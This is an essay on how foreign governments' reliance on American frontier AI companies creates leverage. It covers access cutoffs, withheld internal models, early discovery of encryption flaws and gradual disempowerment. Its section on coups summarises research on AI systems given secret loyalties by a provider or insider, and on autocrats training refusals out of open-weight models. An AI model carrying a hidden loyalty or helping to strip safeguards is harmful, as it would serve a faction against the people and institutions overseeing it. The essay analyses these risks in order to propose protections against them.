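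The balance of power between the American state and its AI companies shifted quickly in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported on 9 June that the two companies now decided who got the best tools for cyber defence. Three days later the Commerce Department overruled Anthropic. In The Straits Times' *American AI dominance is going to create new issues for sovereignty* (2026), Ross Douthat sees three possible outcomes: nationalisation in all but name, a corporate takeover of government, or a milder "too-big-to-fail symbiosis". In all three cases, someone in America decides whether a ministry in Lisbon keeps its model. A company would mostly want money in return, while a government might want a change of policy.

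### What a threat to cut off access is worth

Suppose a foreign frontier model is worth $500 million a year to a government, and its best fallback is worth $480 million. (All the figures here are invented.) The fallback might be a rival's model, an open-weight one or officials working by hand. Moving to it costs $60 million, so a government that loses access gets $420 million of value that year instead of $500 million. It should be willing to concede anything worth less than $80 million to avoid the loss. In symbols,

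L = A − (F − s)

where L is the leverage, A the yearly value of access, F the yearly value of the best fallback and s the cost of moving to it.

The table compares two cases. In one, the frontier model is consistently worth $100 million a year more than the fallback. In the other, the gap starts at $20 million a year and doubles every year. Moving costs $60 million in both cases.

| Year | Steady gap ($m) | Leverage ($m) | Widening gap ($m) | Leverage ($m) |
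|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 160 | 20 | 80 |
| 2 | 100 | 160 | 40 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 160 | 80 | 140 |
| 4 | 100 | 160 | 160 | 220 |
| 5 | 100 | 160 | 320 | 380 |

In year 1 the government with the widening gap looks much safer, but by year 4 it is more exposed than the one with the steady gap. If the threat is a permanent cutoff, it is more exposed from the start. Ignoring interest, over five years it would lose $620 million in value and spend $60 million on the move, for a total of $680 million, compared with $560 million for the government with the steady gap.

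A prepared fallback also removes a smaller share of the provider's leverage as the gap widens. If the government halves its moving cost by keeping a second model tested and ready, leverage in the widening case falls from $80 million to $50 million in year 1, but only from $380 million to $350 million in year 5. Much of the advice governments receive, such as to write portable software and sign a second supplier, lowers the moving cost, s. Reducing the rest of the leverage requires a better fallback model. Leaving early doesn't help, because a government that moves in year 1 gives up the $620 million voluntarily.

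For a benefits office, the gap is probably steady or even shrinking, because a letter about housing allowances can only be improved so much. In cyber defence, the gap seems more likely to widen, because the value of a defender's tool depends on what the attackers have.

### Stronger models than the ones on sale

In December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the closed models on sale, but Anthropic and OpenAI also have models that they don't sell.

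In its August risk report, Anthropic called one of these "Model 2". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff used it heavily for coding, agent work and generating data. It was a "noticeable improvement" for many internal tasks, though a smaller step than from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release. This suggests that the gap between its internal and released models is modest and has an innocent explanation.

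In November, more than two dozen sources told *Scoop* that both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones (Mills, 2026). Many employees reportedly doubted that these models could be released safely, and some people at the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The sources are anonymous, and some insiders want training to stop altogether, which may give them reason to stress the danger. But part of the claim has public support, since an unreleased version of Claude was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which was posed in 1859.

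The companies say they hold models back for safety. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's own safety rules. Whatever the motive, holding models back widens the gap between the best model and the one a foreign ministry can buy. But a model gives its makers less power than its test scores suggest if they struggle to control it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

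A model that nobody can buy doesn't appear in the leverage formula, because a provider can't threaten to withdraw something it never supplied. Its owner can still use it for research or to build products, and can offer it to chosen customers as a favour, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Mills also describes a proposal for companies to keep the most capable AI to themselves and sell products made with it, in science and other fields. A health ministry might then have to buy a finished drug from the only company able to design it, with no model to rent and no work of its own to move to another provider.

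### When AI speeds up AI research

Internal models matter most if companies use them to build the next ones. In its August report, Anthropic noted signs that AI was speeding up the company's research and development. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* quotes an employee who had "barely written a line of code since fable" and another who had written almost none in about a month at the company. These are anecdotes from people whose employer sells a coding tool, and writing code is only part of research.

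If progress speeds up, the same lag in months means a larger gap in ability. Suppose the best models gain 12 points a year on some test. A follower four months behind trails by 4 points. If the pace triples to 36 points a year, the same four-month lag leaves it 12 points behind. This assumes the follower speeds up as much as the leader, but a company with a much better AI research assistant than its rivals could extend its lead in months too.

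Douthat raises the possibility that open models will fall behind closed ones "in an accelerating loop". This had not clearly happened by December 2026, when open-weight models were still only months behind. Developers who are behind can also use AI to help them, and they can train on the leading models' answers. But the measured lag leaves out models that companies keep internal, so outsiders probably would not see the first signs of such a loop.

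### Who hears of a discovery first

The US National Security Agency warned on 2 December that some widely used encryption was weaker than people had believed. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models, and that they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

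VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, traces the private talks back to the summer. The companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. A foreign finance ministry that protected its files with the affected methods may therefore have run a risk for months that a foreign intelligence agency knew about and it did not. (Washington may have told close allies earlier.)

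The head start seems to have done little harm in this case. There is no public evidence that the NSA used the findings, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. Anyone can also adopt the American government's published standards for post-quantum cryptography (encryption designed to withstand quantum computers), which the weaknesses don't affect.

A standing arrangement would matter more, and the NSA is considering one, according to *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The rule would give the agency a first look at any significant finding in AI-assisted code-breaking. The NSA may also require security clearances for sensitive work and limit what commercial customers can do. The report's sources said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused their research at the agency's request, although VandeHei was unsure that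 every company had. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements.

In July, Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected a system in use, so publication was safe. This time the companies will not publish their methods, according to Constantin's *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (2026). They have good reason, since publication would help attackers. But the most dangerous findings are also the most valuable to a code-breaking agency, and the companies' home state will learn of them first.

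Equal access to models would not fully solve this problem. OpenAI and Anthropic are limiting customers' use of their models to look for weaknesses in widely used cryptography, so a foreign cyber agency with a paid account may be unable to repeat the work. Farrell and Newman distinguished the power to watch others through a network hub from the power to cut them off from it. Learning about weaknesses before others do is a further advantage that requires no threat.

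### Skills that ministries stop teaching

A government can also weaken its own fallback. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper on how people could lose influence as AI takes over their work, describes "anticipatory disinvestment" (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that firms and individuals stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to take it over, before AI can do the work. The shortage of skilled people then makes automation more necessary.

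A benefits agency that expects AI agents to judge claims in 2029 might stop training caseworkers in 2027. For a while it would notice only the savings. If a shutdown then cut off every model it could use, judging claims by hand would be a much weaker fallback than before.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a mechanism but give no data from ministries. Most current use of AI is too shallow to make officials forget housing law. A ministry could check cheaply for this loss of knowledge by having some officials work without AI for a week each year and comparing their results.

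### Coups in a state that rents its models

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could let a small group seize power even in an established democracy. Coups have always needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and officials, who can refuse. A leader needs fewer of these people if AI systems can do their work. The paper describes three dangers: AI systems that openly obey one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and a small group's exclusive access to the best AI abilities in areas such as planning, weapons design and hacking.

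They mostly concern countries with their own frontier AI projects. In a country that relies on foreign models, a president who wants an obedient AI workforce would have to get it from a foreign company. This dependence gives a democracy some protection from its own executive, because the provider's rules may forbid the work, its model may refuse to do it, and the provider or its home government can cut off access.

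The protection is weak. Martorell and colleagues found that models differ widely in how often they refuse to help someone gain power, so a would-be autocrat could choose one that rarely refuses, or download an open-weight model and train the refusals out. The national hosting that protects a ministry from the US government therefore also removes a foreign check on the ministry's own government. A parliament that pays for national hosting could replace that check, for example by requiring a court or an audit office to consent before anyone retrains the model, and by keeping logs that the executive can't delete.

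Secret loyalties are a greater danger to a state that rents access to a model than to one that controls its own. A provider, a disloyal employee or an intelligence service could train a model to favour someone in rare circumstances. Davidson and colleagues recommend audits to catch this, but a customer of a closed model can't audit the weights. There is no public record of anyone planting such a loyalty in a model that a government uses, but that is only mildly reassuring, because a customer probably couldn't find a well-hidden one.

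Any group with exclusive access to the AI is likely to be abroad. Foreign powers have supported coups with money and weapons, and a provider's home state could similarly give one faction better AI or close its opponents' accounts. Davidson and colleagues advise governments to buy military AI from several providers and to prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. Using several providers would not protect a dependent state from this kind of foreign interference if they were all based in the same country.

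The argument depends on AI that can replace soldiers and senior officials, but government AI agents such as Ukraine's still follow fixed procedures. A more immediate danger is that ministers have capable models while a parliamentary committee has nothing comparable for examining a thousand-page bill. Davidson and colleagues want technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive. A dependent state could start by giving its parliament, courts and auditors the same model versions as its ministries, under accounts that no minister can close.

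### Gradual disempowerment in a dependent state

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken governments' incentive to look after their citizens without anyone plotting it. States serve people partly because voters can remove governments, and partly because states need people to work, pay taxes, staff the police and obey the law without constant coercion. AI could do much of this work. Competition between states, potential savings and the appeal of an administration that never disobeys would all encourage governments to adopt it, and they would then need their citizens less.

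Oil states are the main precedent. Political scientists call a government a "rentier state" when it lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on its citizens, and such governments tend to be less answerable to their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes on AI profits to have a similar effect. In the milder outcome, which they call relative disempowerment, people get good services and less crime but lose influence over the state. In the extreme outcome, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to keep even basic freedoms.

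The comparison works less well for a dependent state, because another country can tax most of the provider's profits. Suppose workers in such a state earn $10 billion a year and pay $3 billion of it in tax. Employers replace them all with foreign AI, which costs $4 billion a year, and pay 20 per cent tax on the $6 billion they save. If the workers find no other jobs, the government's revenue falls from $3 billion to $1.2 billion. A 20 per cent levy on the AI fees would raise another $800 million at most, and the provider's home state might resist it. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

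This government would be poorer than an oil state and would still rely on what its citizens earn. It would therefore have more reason to listen to them than Kulveit and colleagues suggest, unless it came to depend on payments from the provider or the provider's home state. The incentive to neglect citizens would be strongest in the countries that collect the AI profits, while the dependent states would mainly lose income and bargaining power.

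Kulveit and colleagues point out that officials interpret and apply laws, and can refuse an order they think is wrong. When a government uses a foreign model to apply a housing rule, some of that discretion passes to the company that trained the model. The model might refuse an unlawful instruction that a frightened official would have obeyed. But it would refuse according to the company's rules, which voters in the dependent state can't change.

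*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. Several interruptions occurred in 2026, including an export order and delayed releases, though unreleased models improved in the meantime. The rentier pattern also has exceptions, such as Norway, which was a firm democracy when it found oil in 1969 and still is. The paper identifies a plausible pressure on governments but doesn't estimate its strength.

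### What pushes the other way

Competitors can respond quickly when a provider withholds a model. When Anthropic withheld Mythos in April, its head of safety testing, Logan Graham, expected other companies to release models with similar capabilities in six to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). By 9 June OpenAI was already offering security specialists a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails. A rival gives a dependent government a better fallback, which reduces the first provider's leverage, but it does little to reduce the US government's leverage when both companies are American.

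The providers also need foreign customers. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, expect the big American cloud companies to spend roughly $725 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, which is hard to justify from sales in one country. The wish to sell can also loosen restrictions. As Anthropic prepared to list its shares, it advertised that its new models would interrupt medical and biology questions 85 per cent less often (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). This check on the providers' power would weaken if they earned more by using their best models themselves than by selling access to them.

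Some American politicians and investors also dislike limits on access. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that, after the June restrictions, David Sacks warned that the United States would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril". Foreign governments benefit from this pressure but can't direct it.

A few states control something that AI companies cannot do without. For example, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. A home state with $380 million of leverage under the formula would have to weigh that against the cost of whatever the other side can withhold. If a retaliatory delay in chipmaking equipment would cost the home state $400 million, it would have much less reason to threaten to cut off a model.

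Real disputes are less balanced. A home state can cut off a model within hours, whereas chip factories can go on using the machines they already have. The United States also has leverage over ASML, which relies on its San Diego plant for the light source in its most advanced machines, and the Dutch government has restricted the company's sales to China under American pressure. Portugal has no equivalent of ASML, and it benefits from the Dutch position only if the Netherlands is willing to risk a large export business to protect another country's ministries.

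Energy gives more countries something to bargain with. A state that hosts a large data centre can threaten its permits or power supply once the company has spent the money. The economist Raymond Vernon called this pattern the "obsolescing bargain", after seeing host countries gain power over foreign mines and oil wells once the investors could no longer leave. But AI chips fall behind within a few years, while an oil well produces for decades, so a host that demands too much may never receive the next generation of chips. China is in a stronger position than any dependent state because it refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths and leads in power generation, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. That limits what the United States can do to China, but it does little for countries such as Portugal or Kenya.

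Finally, coercion drives customers away. The day after the June order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and promised access without borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Graylin and Rosenwasser say the timing was no coincidence. They may be right about the marketing, but Z.ai must have trained its model well before the order. They also report that Chinese open-weight models had under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, and about 61 per cent of use among the top models in 2026. Most of that rise can't be a reaction to the June order. OpenRouter also attracts developers who like to switch models, so its figures are a poor guide to what ministries do.

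Leaving a foreign provider reduces its leverage over the long run only if doing so improves the alternative. European governments that feared losing access to GPS paid to build Galileo. A ministry that downloads the open-weight model Qwen for free protects itself for now, but it doesn't help fund a better version.

### Whether fewer developers would be easier to govern

Some people concerned about AI's dangers see an advantage in having few frontier developers, because a government can inspect three companies more easily than thirty, and three can more easily agree to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a related case against open weights in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. The encryption episode supports the case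 for few developers. The NSA could ask a handful of companies to pause dangerous research, which gave everyone else some time to replace weak encryption. The request would probably have failed with thirty developers, some of them abroad.

Critics such as Sacks reply that scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the largest companies from competition in the name of safety. The Stimson Center adds that restrictions gain only a little time, because open models and foreign closed ones will soon have the same abilities. It would rather spend time and money on patching software and strengthening networks, and notes that the Trump administration has proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cyber security agency's 2027 budget. Davidson and colleagues worry that a single centralised AI project would make a coup easier, and advise against one unless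 it is necessary to reduce other risks.

Both sides could be right about different periods. Having only a few developers helps in an emergency that lasts months, such as the replacement of weak encryption. Over decades, it leaves more power with the companies and with whichever government supervises them. That government may act in secret, and foreign customers cannot object to decisions they never hear about. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several.

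The argument also leaves open who would govern the companies. Washington can supervise three companies in California more easily than thirty around the world, but Portugal has no authority over any of them. Inspectors from several countries could share the work. Britain's AI Security Institute came closest to this, but its early access depended on Washington's consent, as the White House's request in September showed.
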